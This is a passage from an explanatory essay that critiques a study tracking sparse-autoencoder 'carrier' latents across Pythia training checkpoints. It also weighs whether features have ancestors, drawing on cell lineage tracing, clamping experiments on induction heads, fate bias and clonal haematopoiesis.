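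In another test, they replaced each carrier's final decoder direction with its direction from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the carriers. They conclude that the carriers' firing patterns were largely fixed by step 1,000 and that later training mainly adjusted their directions.

However, part of this contrast comes from how the study selected carriers. It matched latents between checkpoints by their firing patterns, so those patterns were bound to stay similar, but it did not require their directions to be similar. The damage from the replacement is also hard to interpret, because an outdated direction adds an error as well as removing the right contribution. Substituting random directions of the same length would show how much damage any wrong direction does.

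### Predicting carriers from step 1,000

Stecher and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from six properties of a latent at step 1,000, whether it would become a persistent carrier. The AUROC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, so the classifier ranked a randomly chosen future carrier above a randomly chosen latent that did not become one at least four times out of five.

Picking out the carriers from all the latents is much harder. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 3,198 latents alive at step 1,000 were future carriers. The 37 latents that the classifier ranked highest included only 4 of them, though that is 9.3 times as many as chance would give. Even the top 370 included only 17 future carriers.

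The most useful properties were firing entropy, which is high for latents with broad firing patterns, and the Containment Index. If broad latents are easier to match, the classifier may partly be predicting which latents the tracker can follow. Testing the classifier on SAEs refitted to a single checkpoint would show how much of its success comes from this.

Stecher and colleagues trained the classifier on three layers and tested it on the fourth to show that it hadn't simply learned which layers contain carriers. They report AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79 in Pythia-160M, including 0.76 for layer 11. But layer 11 had no carriers, and an AUROC requires both carriers and non-carriers, so 0.76 can't be the AUROC for that layer.

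### What the study means by descendants

Stecher and colleagues place 31% of active latents in Pythia-160M under the carriers at step 1,000 and 64% by the end of training. In Pythia-410M, the share rises from 23% to 53%. They describe carriers as seeds that recruit later latents as their descendants.

These descendants are latents with overlapping firing patterns. The method links a broad latent to a narrower one if the broad latent fires on a large enough share of the tokens on which the narrower one fires. The researchers set the required share so that they would expect no more than ten links by chance at each checkpoint, and kept only links that appeared in at least 80% of 30 random resamplings of the tokens. A latent belongs to the scaffold if a path of links leads to it from any carrier. The narrower latent does not have to appear later than the broad one, and the researchers did not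 observe one latent developing from another.

Latent 4795, a carrier in layer 8 of Pythia-160M, responds to words that open a sentence, such as "Although", "Despite" and "However", and has a Containment Index of 243. Of its 15 direct descendants in the published example, four are in layer 2 and four in layer 5, which the network computes before layer 8. One descendant responds to past-tense verbs and another to nouns such as "leader". Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that only three of the broad latents below it are real specialisations of its theme, and attribute the other links to where words tend to occur in text.

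Some links may join a feature to itself. Each layer in Pythia adds to the activation vector it receives, so a feature represented in layer 2 can still be present in layer 8. The SAEs for the two layers would then have latents that fire on nearly the same tokens, and the method could record one as a descendant of the other.

Paths can also connect latents that never fire on the same token. Suppose a link requires the broader latent to fire on half of the narrower one's tokens. If A fires on half of B's tokens and B fires on half of C's, a path leads from A to C. But A could be silent on all the tokens that B and C share, so A and C might never fire together.

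Stecher and colleagues considered whether feature absorption could produce the links. They compared the eight strongest tokens of each linked pair and found that 99.6% of the 916 links in the scaffold had an overlap of less than half. This is weak evidence against absorption, because a latent that fires on 1,000 tokens and one that fires on 100 of the same tokens could easily have different top eight tokens. Their comparison of directions is stronger. In Pythia-410M, the typical cosine similarity between linked latents was 4.3 times that of unlinked carriers in the same two layers. The links therefore reflect more than chance, although a single feature present in both layers would give the same result.

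The scaffold in Pythia-160M grew partly because latents disappeared elsewhere. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the share of latents under carriers rose from 45% to 62%, but the number of these latents rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. Meanwhile, the total number of active latents fell by 820, with 573 of those losses in layer 11. Pythia-410M had no such collapse, and its share still rose by 30 percentage points over training, so the growth doesn't depend on this effect alone.

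Latents under the carriers also fired on fewer tokens than those outside, by a factor of 4.4 in Pythia-160M and 2.0 in Pythia-410M. Stecher and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scaffold organises increasingly specialised features. However, the method draws links only from broader latents to narrower ones, which by itself makes narrow latents more likely to end up inside the scaffold.

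*Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks*, a companion study of image classifiers, comes closer to testing whether early features shape later ones, because it intervened in training. Across 55 training runs, features shared by many classes developed first, then features for broad groups of classes, and finally features for individual classes. When the researchers corrupted the boundaries between the broad groups, the networks became worse at learning finer distinctions. This suggests fine-grained learning in those networks depends on coarser learning, but it can't show that a particular carrier in Pythia produced the latents placed beneath it.

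### The collapse of layer 11

The most striking event in the study is a mass death in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the model's last layer. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents there fell from 612 to 39. A drop like this could simply mean that the SAE had failed. To find out, Stecher and colleagues measured the layer's activations directly:

| Step | Average vector length | Largest activation | Effective rank | Active latents |
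|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 93.9 | 138 | 85 | 578 |
| 80,000 | 62.0 | 108 | 84 | 612 |
| 120,000 | 98.8 | 15.3 | 28 | 39 |
| 143,000 | 108.0 | 15.0 | 13 | 37 |

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the activations vary substantially along. It would be 13 if the variation were spread evenly over 13 perpendicular directions and absent from all others. The first three measurements don't involve an SAE, so they show that the network itself changed.

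The largest activation fell sevenfold because the layer lost its outlier channels, a few positions in the vector with values far larger than the rest. Some decline is normal. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found that very large activations in the early and late layers of Pythia models grow for about 60,000 steps and then shrink. In the last layer the study examined in Pythia-410M, the largest activation fell from 312 to 102 late in training, but gradually.

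The variation that remained in layer 11 was concentrated in directions that the output matrix reads. Stecher and colleagues argue that an SAE with 32 active latents per token can't usefully divide activations that vary almost evenly across only about 13 dimensions. The SAE learned a fixed group of about 37 latents that fire on nearly every token. Fitting it on ten times as many tokens gave 38 active latents instead of 37, so the short fits can't explain the collapse.

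Low effective rank isn't enough to cause a collapse like this. Layer 11 of Pythia-410M had an effective rank of only 6 by the end of training, yet its SAE still worked and the layer still contained carriers. Stecher and colleagues therefore attribute the deaths to a combination of falling rank, the loss of outlier channels and the shift towards the output matrix. The comparison supports this explanation, but they did not test it by changing any of the three factors separately.

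They also write that the model's loss kept falling throughout this period, in which case ordinary measures of performance would not reveal the event. Other research on the same model contradicts this claim. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports that the model's smoothed training loss was lowest at about step 77,300, just before the collapse. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that the loss of small Pythia models rises late in training. In models with up to 160 million weights, the last layer's activation vectors abruptly became more alike at around the same time. Pythia-160M's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the end of training.

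Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the small number of dimensions in these models' activations, which limits the range of word probabilities that the output matrix can express. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) doubt that low rank is the cause. They trained a 14-million-weight model that matched the smallest Pythia except in the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither its loss nor the effective rank of its output matrix deteriorated in the same way. Another of their models had a much lower effective rank, but its loss did not rise.

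van der Wal and colleagues found that performance declined during training at every size they studied except 410 million weights, so their extra runs of Pythia-160M could show whether the collapse in layer 11 happens regularly. The deaths in that layer shouldn't count as hundreds of separate losses, because a single change in its geometry accounts for most of them. Nor had the whole network necessarily lost those features. Layer 8 still had 568 active latents at step 120,000, and some of the features may have remained there after the SAE could no longer find them in layer 11.

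## Whether features have ancestors

Stecher and colleagues describe narrow latents as descendants of a carrier, meaning that the carrier fires on many of the same tokens. Biologists who call one cell a descendant of another mean that it came from the other through one or more divisions. Looking alike is neither necessary nor sufficient for two cells to be related in this way. For features to have ancestors in this sense, a network would need something that does what division and inheritance do in an embryo.

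### What makes ancestry true of cells

Every cell comes from the division of exactly one parent, apart from special cases such as fertilisation, so a family of cells forms a tree. *On the journey from nematode to human* (Shapiro, 2018) describes the nematode's tree, in which the fertilised egg is the root, the cells that have divided are the branches, and the 959 body cells are the leaves.

A parent cell also passes material to its daughters, including its genome and any marks in the DNA. Natural mutations can serve as marks, but *Using single‐cell genomics to understand developmental processes and cell fate decisions* notes that too few occur per division to resolve short periods. *A New Generation of Lineage Tracing Dynamically Records Cell Fate Choices* explains that fixed barcodes can't show how a founder cell's descendants are related to one another.

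*High-throughput dense reconstruction of cell lineages* describes GESTALT, the first method to reconstruct cell lineages from barcodes that accumulate edits. Researchers gave zebrafish embryos an array of ten target sequences and injected the cutting enzyme Cas9 at the one-cell stage. When Cas9 cuts a target, the cell repairs it imperfectly and leaves a small insertion or deletion. Edits build up over many divisions until the targets are used up, and a single target can acquire any of dozens to hundreds of different edits, according to *Connecting past and present*.

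An invented example shows how the edits give a tree:

| Cell | Edits | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | neuron |
| 2 | A, B, D | muscle |
| 3 | A, C | neuron |
| 4 | A, C, E | skin |

All four cells carry A, so edit A happened in a common ancestor. Cells 1 and 2 share B, and cells 3 and 4 share C, so the lineage split in two after A. Sorting the cells by appearance would group the two neurons together, although each is more closely related to a cell of another type. This happens in the worm, where a few neurons are sisters of muscle cells.

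Edits can also show when a tree is the wrong description. If they had occurred at random in unrelated cells, many groups of cells sharing an edit would overlap without one containing the other. For example, one cell might carry edits A and B, another A and C, and a third B and C. No tree in which each edit happens once and persists can produce that pattern. Similarity scores don't provide this check, because a clustering program will build a tree from any table of similarities, even one for features with no ancestors.

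### The same conditions in a network

Networks come closest to meeting the condition that material passes on. Each training step adds a small change to the existing weights, so most of what is there at one step carries over to the next. But a feature has no weights of its own. Suppose a layer multiplies the vector h that it receives by a matrix W. Training on a token with input vector h_j changes W by −ηg h_jᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For another token, with input vector h_i, the output changes by

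−ηg (h_j · h_i)

If two tokens' input vectors are perpendicular, training on one token doesn't change the output for the other. In superposition, the vectors for different features overlap slightly. If both vectors have length 1 and an overlap (dot product) of 0.1, the second token's output moves a tenth as far as the first's. Text that contains one feature therefore shifts the directions of many others, so a feature late in training has been shaped by many earlier features rather than by a single parent.

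When two features replace one, training has changed the shared weights so that tokens which used to produce similar vectors now produce different ones. Nothing in the network has divided into two copies, as a cell does. Features also have no inherited mark like those used to trace cell lineages. A researcher could add a small, recognisable change to the weights behind a feature, but later training could erase it, and it would affect other features from the start because they use the same weights.

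Some parts of a network keep their identity throughout training. An attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, has its weights in the same place at every checkpoint, so head 3 of layer 2 can be tracked without matching. But a head that takes on a new function is more like a cell changing type than a parent cell producing a daughter.

### Three relations that could count as descent

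The claim that a later feature came from an earlier one could mean that they have the same activation profile, that the earlier direction moved continuously into the later one, or that the later feature formed because of the earlier one. These relations often disagree:

| Case | Same activation profile | Continuously moving direction | Causal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that continues across step 1,000 | yes, by the crosscoder's assumption | unclear | untested |
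| Feature that drifts after its meaning settles | yes | yes | untested |
| Latent that shifts to an unrelated word | no | possibly | untested |
| Attention to grammatical neighbours, then grammatical ability | no | no | largely supported |

Ge and colleagues found that feature directions made a near-perpendicular turn around step 1,000. Whether they moved continuously depends on what happened between checkpoints. A direction that turned 90 degrees between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 would have moved less than 0.2 degrees per step on average, so its path could be smooth even though its start and end are perpendicular.

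This makes continuity a weak test, because small changes in the weights tend to move every direction gradually, including one that ends up representing something unrelated. The late drift that Xu and colleagues found causes the opposite problem. Comparing only the first and last directions could make a feature look like two unrelated ones, even if its profile had stayed the same.

A shared profile is also weak evidence of descent, because a network that lost a feature could learn it again from similar text.

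Causal dependence doesn't require any resemblance, and checkpoints alone can't establish it. Researchers have to change the training run.

### Clamping parts of a network during training

The most detailed experiments of this kind concern induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They rely on previous-token heads in an earlier layer, which record at each position which token came before. In Pythia-6.9B, previous-token features appear before induction features during training, so they look like natural candidates for parents.

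Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied attention heads in a small transformer with two layers of eight heads each in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Each input showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then repeated one of the images. The network had to give that image's label. At first it guessed between the two labels and was right 50% of the time. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

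To find out what the heads depended on, the researchers fixed chosen activations at ideal values throughout training and let the rest of the network learn. They call this clamping, and they took the idea from optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how it works. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and it works when their product is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², training changes a at the rate

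da/dt = (1 − abc)bc

If all three strengths start at 0.01, a at first grows at a rate of only about 0.0001, because b and c are still too weak for an increase in a to reduce the loss much. b and c grow just as slowly, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. If b and c are clamped at 1, a starts growing about 10,000 times as fast and approaches its final value smoothly. Each part depends on the other two, so none of them is the parent of the rest.

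The real network behaved similarly. When Singh and colleagues clamped one first-layer head to attend to the previous token, the sudden improvement looked much the same. When they supplied the complete output of ideal previous-token heads, the improvement took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they clamped the whole matching operation, leaving the network to learn only how to copy labels, the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token heads, the matching in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output.

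These experiments supplied a finished part, so they show that its absence had been holding the others back. Removing a part tests more directly whether it is needed. Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the second-layer heads throughout training, and whichever head remained still learned the task almost perfectly, but later. So no induction head needed another one as a parent. The links to the first layer were many-to-many. The strongest induction head could use any of three previous-token heads, and one of those could also serve two other induction heads.

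The study also shows why curves from ordinary checkpoints are a poor guide to dependence. In the mathematical model, *a* seemed to emerge suddenly during unclamped training. Clamping showed that *a* would have grown smoothly by itself and that *b* and *c* delayed it. A decoder norm that rises suddenly could have the same explanation.

One of their checks comes close to a test of inheritance. Networks from different random starts all formed previous-token and induction heads, so the same functions appeared without shared ancestry. But when the researchers paired a network's untrained second layer with a trained first layer, the second layer learned much faster if the first came from a network with the same random start. The trained first layers did the same job but stored the information along different directions, so comparing their functions would not have revealed the difference.

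### A precondition is not a parent

If removing an early feature stops a later one from forming, the early feature was a precondition for the later one, but not necessarily its parent. In the worm, the vulva fails to develop if a researcher destroys the nearby anchor cell, which sends the signal that starts the process, yet the vulva's cells do not descend from the anchor cell. For one feature to be the parent of another in anything like the biological sense, training would also have to build the later one out of the weights that produced the earlier one.

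Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) give a good example of a precondition in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Early in training, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as the adjective and noun in "ugly nests". Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

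To test the connection, they added a penalty for attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty applied throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur. After 100,000 steps, the model scored 67% on the grammar test, compared with 74% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. This supports the idea that grammatical ability depends on this attention, though much of the ability developed anyway. The penalty was also still active during testing, so the lower score could reflect the lack of this attention then as well as earlier in training.

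To isolate the effect of early training, Chen and colleagues varied when the penalty ended. Suppressing grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the model's predictions at 100,000 steps, although the advantage faded with longer training. After much longer suppression, the abrupt rise in grammatical attention never occurred, even once the penalty was removed. They infer that this kind of attention competes with another useful strategy. An early feature can support one later ability while holding back another, which a family tree cannot show.

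### Induction heads as ancestors

The most explicit claim of ancestry concerns function-vector heads, which use examples in the prompt to work out a task, such as naming a country's capital. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had suggested that induction heads might themselves perform such abstract tasks, after finding some that helped with translation and pattern matching. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that the two kinds of head are mostly distinct in finished models, but that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads.

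Yin and Steinhardt followed attention heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored highly for induction earlier, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No heads changed in the opposite direction. They favor the explanation that learning induction helps heads learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but this doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never scored highly for induction. They also consider whether some heads perform both functions at once, and they suggest removing induction heads during training as a test.

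Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a close version of that test. They trained a model with a billion weights and ignored its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier repeated pair. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and removed most of the training pressure to form induction heads. Only one of the 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the standard measure of induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens hardly affected copying in the first 5,000 steps, so having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't alone explain the change.

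The model still learned abstract tasks, at about the same time as the ordinary one. On 34 of them, its average accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples in the prompt, the model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Function-vector heads also developed and remained important for these tasks.

This is strong evidence that function-vector heads don't need the usual burst of induction heads. Weak induction heads may still have played a role, because copying was reduced but not eliminated. The result also doesn't show whether particular heads in the ordinary model changed from induction heads to function-vector heads. Both models started from the same random weights, so researchers could compare them head by head. If the heads that made this change in the ordinary model also became function-vector heads when copying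 was suppressed, their earlier function probably didn't lead to the later one.

A head's starting weights might suit it to both functions, one after the other, just as they seem to suit some heads to induction. Şahin and colleagues fed an untrained network the output of a layer containing trained previous-token heads. Some later heads immediately showed a slight tendency towards induction, with the highest score rising from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest induction heads at the end of ordinary training.

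A later paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), describes a case that no family tree could represent. The researchers trained a small transformer on a similar image task, but each kind of character kept the same label throughout training. The network first read the label from the matching example. Later it switched to recalling the label it had memorised, though only if that label appeared somewhere in the input. The second-layer heads hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, all but the very earliest behaved almost as before. The change came from the first-layer heads, which stopped attending to the previous token.

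The strategy that eventually took over also helped the first one form. On data that only the first strategy could solve, the network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from the end of the original run. Even a second layer from a network trained only on the memorising strategy helped, provided they took it from the middle of that training. Because the two strategies share parts, progress on the slower one can speed up the faster one, even though the faster one appears first. The order in which features appear therefore doesn't show which feature depends on which.

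### What the metaphor gets right

The comparison with cells may set too strict a standard for ancestry. People have two parents, and biologists still speak of ancestry when species interbreed, so an account that gives a feature several parents could still be true. Every network also has a real chain of inheritance, since each checkpoint comes from the previous one through a series of small changes to the weights.

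Whole models can have family trees in nearly the biological sense. When developers copy a checkpoint and fine-tune each copy differently, the resulting daughter models all inherit their parent's weights. If two of them contain similar features that were already in the parent, common descent is a reasonable explanation. Common descent can't explain similar features in two models trained from different random initial weights.

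For a single training run, Stecher and colleagues' term "life history" is easier to defend than "descendant". A life history requires a feature to appear, persist and disappear, but not to have parents. When one feature's firing pattern contains another's, the first feature is broader, and it would be clearer to describe the relation that way.

### Homology and dependency graphs

Biologists also compare structures that organisms don't copy directly. A child's arm, for example, develops anew using inherited genes rather than growing out of a parent's arm. Biologists call two structures homologous if they correspond because of common ancestry, and analogous if they are similar for another reason. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings, because the two groups evolved flight separately.

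Homology suits features better than cell division does, because a network computes its features again from inherited weights each time it runs. Features at two checkpoints would be homologous if the same inherited weights accounted for both, and analogous if the network had learned the same thing twice. To distinguish the two, a researcher could erase a feature from the weights at the earlier checkpoint and continue training. If the feature returned much faster than it had first formed, some of the inherited weights were probably still contributing. If it returned just as slowly, little of the earlier version had remained to help. The boundary between homologous and analogous features would still be vague, because features share weights and training keeps changing those weights.

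Homology describes continuity, but it doesn't show which features help others to form. A directed graph can record those dependencies. Each arrow would record an experimental result, such as "suppressing feature A between steps 1,000 and 5,000 delayed feature B by 3,000 steps". A feature could have several incoming arrows, and some arrows could mark competition. If A and B help each other, as the parts of an induction circuit do, the graph needs a separate entry for each feature at each stage of training. An arrow can then run from A at step 1,000 to B at step 2,000, and another from B at step 1,000 to A at step 2,000, without forming a loop.

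With about 50 carriers, building such a graph would take 50 training runs to suppress each one individually and another 1,225 to suppress every pair. Testing pairs matters because one feature can compensate for the loss of another. In the finished network that Singh and colleagues first studied, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, although that head alone could reach 98%.

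Features would also be harder to suppress than heads. A feature's direction moves during training, and the network might represent the same property along another direction that the dictionary misses. Researchers could avoid tracking the direction by removing the feature's training signal, as Şahin and colleagues did for copying, but they would need to know which tokens teach the network that feature. They could start by suppressing a few carriers and checking whether the latents beneath them still form, then suppress equally active latents from outside the scaffold for comparison. If the latents beneath a carrier formed on time without it, they would not depend on it or descend from it.

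## Fate bias and clonal expansion applied to features

Fate bias describes which types a cell's descendants tend to become, and clonal expansion describes how many descendants it produces. Biologists measure both with inherited marks, which features lack. Researchers can still define a fate bias for a feature, because they can continue training from the same checkpoint many times. Clonal expansion is harder to apply to features, because a network doesn't copy them.

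### How biologists measure fate bias

Researchers put a different barcode into each of many immature cells and let the cells divide a few times, so that several sisters carry each barcode. They sequence some of the sisters immediately to see which genes are active, and sequence the rest after they have divided further and matured. Suppose 20 of the late cells carry the same barcode, and 14 are neutrophils, 5 are monocytes and 1 is a mast cell (all types of mature blood cell). The estimated fate bias is then 70% neutrophil, 25% monocyte and 5% mast cell. Sequencing destroys a cell, so researchers can't sequence a cell early and then watch it mature, and instead use its early sister's state as an estimate of its own.

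Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020), in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, applied this design to blood-forming cells from mice. The cells copied their barcodes into RNA, so one round of sequencing read both a cell's barcode and its active genes. The researchers sampled cultured cells on days 2, 4 and 6 and recovered about 49,000 barcoded cells from nearly 6,000 clones.

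A cell's gene activity on day 2 partly predicted what its sisters became. To test whether chance after day 2 decided the rest, the researchers compared sisters that had matured in separate wells. These sisters became the same cell type more often than their early gene activity predicted, which chance alone would not explain, so they shared a bias that the sequencing had not detected. Some of that bias may still have been in gene activity, because single-cell sequencing captures only part of a cell's RNA.

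### The equivalent for a feature

The nearest equivalent for a feature is the probability that it reaches a particular role later in training, given the state of the network now:

b = P(the feature has role R at step T | the training state at step t)

The role could be "still present", or "among the ten latents with the largest effect on subject–verb agreement". The training state includes the weights and the optimiser's running averages. To estimate b, researchers would continue training n times from step t, each time changing the order of the remaining text or the random noise. If the feature reaches the role in k of those runs, the estimate is k/n.

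Fate bias is easier to estimate in networks than in cells. Researchers can measure a checkpoint without destroying it and then continue training from exact copies, so they don't need the equivalent of a sister cell to stand in for what they measured. They can also use one set of continued runs to estimate the bias of every feature at the checkpoint.

A single run can't give this probability. In the following invented example, researchers continue training four times from a checkpoint with four features and record which ones become persistent carriers:

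| Feature | Firing pattern at the checkpoint | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | broad | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| B | broad | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| C | narrow | yes | no | no | yes | 50% |
| D | narrow | no | yes | yes | no | 50% |

After run 1, A and C look the same, although A becomes a carrier in all four runs and C in only two. Four runs are also too few to be sure about A, because a feature with a 50% chance of becoming a carrier would do so in all four runs one time in 16.

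In run 1, half of the broad features and half of the narrow ones become carriers, so a classifier trained on that run to predict carriers from breadth would give every feature a probability of 50%. That is right for C and D and wrong for A and B. The classifier estimates how often features with similar measurements become carriers within one run. The classifier that Stecher and colleagues trained on latents at step 1,000 estimates this kind of frequency, so its success doesn't show how likely any particular latent was to become a carrier.

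A single training run shows what happened to an attention head, but not how likely that outcome was. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* (2026) followed induction heads through the training of several models with about a billion active weights. In one of them, OLMoE, the two heads most selective for induction when the circuit formed later lost nearly all of that selectivity, falling from over 150 times the baseline to at most 3 times. Heads keep their position in the network, so the drop can't be an error in matching heads across checkpoints. Only repeated runs continued from the same checkpoint could show whether the two heads were bound to decline or did so by chance.

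Features have to be matched, and missed matches would bias the estimate downward. Researchers would need to correct the estimate with the latent's own same-checkpoint match rate, because the average rate across latents could be very different.

Researchers could test whether fate bias is a useful concept by adapting Weinreb and colleagues' comparison of sisters. They could make 40 continued runs, estimate each feature's b from 20 of them, and use it to predict the outcomes in the other 20. If these estimates predicted better than breadth, strength and other measurements at the checkpoint, features would have biases that the measurements don't capture. If they did no better, a good classifier would make the extra runs unnecessary.

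### Survival rates in a small network

The closest existing measurement comes from networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied how such networks choose among several possible representations. The network can arrange the numbers around a circle, placing number t at

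(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

where k is the circle's frequency. The random vectors that stand for the numbers before training contain a weak version of every circle. Usually only three to five circles survive training. The frequency identifies each circle, so no matching is needed.

For each of ten sets of starting vectors, the researchers trained 50 networks, redrawing the other weights and the training data each time. A circle's survival rate was the share of those runs in which it became part of the final representation. Circles that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85, but even circles that started near zero sometimes survived.

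A further experiment changed the strength of one circle before training. The circle survived nearly every time when it was made much stronger than the others, and rarely when it was made much weaker. This is better evidence than a classifier can give, because it shows that initial strength affects survival and isn't just associated with it.

The survival rate is still not exactly b, because only the vectors for the numbers stayed fixed. A circle that survives in half the runs might have an even chance in every run, or the other starting weights might fully determine whether it survives. Continuing several runs from the same full set of weights would distinguish these possibilities.

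### What existing training runs can supply

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, used nearly the right design for a different purpose. They trained small language models that read text one byte at a time, made copies at several points, and continued each copy on the same remaining text in a different order. They measured how much the copies' final predictions disagreed, compared with those of models trained separately from the start. If training lasts T steps and the copies separate at step b, the share of disagreement lost is about

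0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Copies that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than copies that are separate from the start. If the same law held for Pythia, separating at step 1,000 of 143,000 would reduce disagreement by only about 9%, so most of the difference between runs' predictions would still be undecided at that step.

This is consistent with the claim that the carriers are largely fixed by step 1,000, because models can share features and still predict differently. It also makes the claim easy to test. If the latents that become carriers are already determined at step 1,000, nearly the same ones should persist in every continuation, even as the predictions diverge.

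An estimate of b is hard to interpret without the step at which the runs separated. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly. A feature's fate might therefore be open at step 10 and nearly settled at step 10,000.

Researchers also need to know whether the differences between features are larger than the differences between repeated runs. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, measured something similar for whole checkpoints. Truong continued each checkpoint of a small modular-addition network three times and tested how it responded to a brief increase in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. After 500 steps, the reproducibility of the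 response was 0.93, where 1 would mean that continuations of the same checkpoint always agreed. It fell over longer periods as differences between the continuations built up.

Truong found that fifteen measurements of a checkpoint helped predict its response relative to other checkpoints in the same run, but were much less useful for finding checkpoints in other runs that would respond similarly. The measurements appeared to improve these matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo versions, which had the extra information scrambled between runs, did at least as well. A predictor of carriers could likewise work within one run of Pythia and fail in another.

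PolyPythias, the collection from van der Wal and colleagues, has ten runs at each of five model sizes, but no two runs share a checkpoint. The random seed changes both the starting weights and the training batches, so researchers can't follow one early feature through ten different runs. Biologists face the same problem when they can't divide a clone. In *Single‐Cell Mitochondrial Lineage Tracing Decodes Fate Decision and Spatial Clonal Architecture*, a team growing blood cells in three-dimensional clusters found it impractical to remove half the cells early and leave the rest to mature, so they barcoded two separate batches and harvested one on day 4 and the other on day 8. The batches had no clones in common, so the team analysed each time point separately.

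Researchers could use PolyPythias to estimate how often a kind of feature has a certain outcome. For example, they could look for latents that detect plural nouns at step 1,000 in each run, then count the runs in which such a latent still matters at the end. The result would be a rough average over different starting weights. If such a latent still mattered in seven runs out of ten, the 95% confidence interval would be about 35% to 93%. With 35 runs out of 50, it would be about 55% to 82%.

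It is also unclear what should count as the same role in different runs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined how the ten Pythia-160M models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". All ten were 91–99% accurate. In two of them a single attention head was enough for the task, four needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining model no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five heads. Blood cells mature into known types, but a role in a network can belong to one component in one run and be divided among several in another. A feature's fate should therefore be defined in a way that allows for shared roles, such as contributing at least a tenth of the effect on a task.

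The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Continuing Pythia from step 1,000 takes over 99% as much computation as training it from scratch, so 50 continuations would take almost as much as training 50 new models. Shorter continuations, say from step 1,000 to step 10,000, would each take about 6% as much as a full run and would cover much of the period in which features change most.

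### Selection and drift in blood

A clone expands when its cells divide faster than they die or leave the tissue. In the best-studied case, clonal haematopoiesis, a stem cell in the bone marrow acquires a mutation and its descendants make up a growing share of the blood. Early estimates found this in over 10% of people above 70, according to *Analysis of somatic mutations in whole blood from 200,618 individuals*. More sensitive methods find dozens of expanding clones in everyone by their sixties or seventies.

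Growth alone doesn't show that the mutation helped. Even if all stem cells are equally fit, some leave more descendants by chance, so the shares of their clones rise and fall randomly. Biologists call this neutral drift. In a simple model with a constant number of equally fit cells, a clone that makes up 10% of them has a 10% chance of eventually taking over. Selection means that a clone grows because its cells have an advantage.

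To tell selection from drift, biologists can follow clones over time. With a constant advantage s, a clone's share f of the cells grows at the rate

df/dt = s f(1 − f)

A clone grows almost exponentially while it is small, then more slowly as fewer other cells remain for it to displace. With an advantage of 10% a year, a clone that starts with 2% of the cells would reach about 7% after 13 years.

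*The Evolution of Polyclonal Competition in Aging Hematopoiesis* fitted curves of this form to 697 clones in 385 people, followed for a median of 13 years. Of the clones that the curves fitted successfully, 67% were growing, 24% were shrinking and 8% had levelled off. Drift should produce growth and shrinkage about equally often, so the excess of growing clones suggests selection. However, the researchers studied only mutations already known to drive growth, which weakens this evidence. Comparisons between people provide further evidence, because drift should not favour the same genes in different people. *Longitudinal dynamics of clonal hematopoiesis identifies gene-specific fitness effects* estimated the advantage conferred by 76 mutations and found that it depended on the gene.

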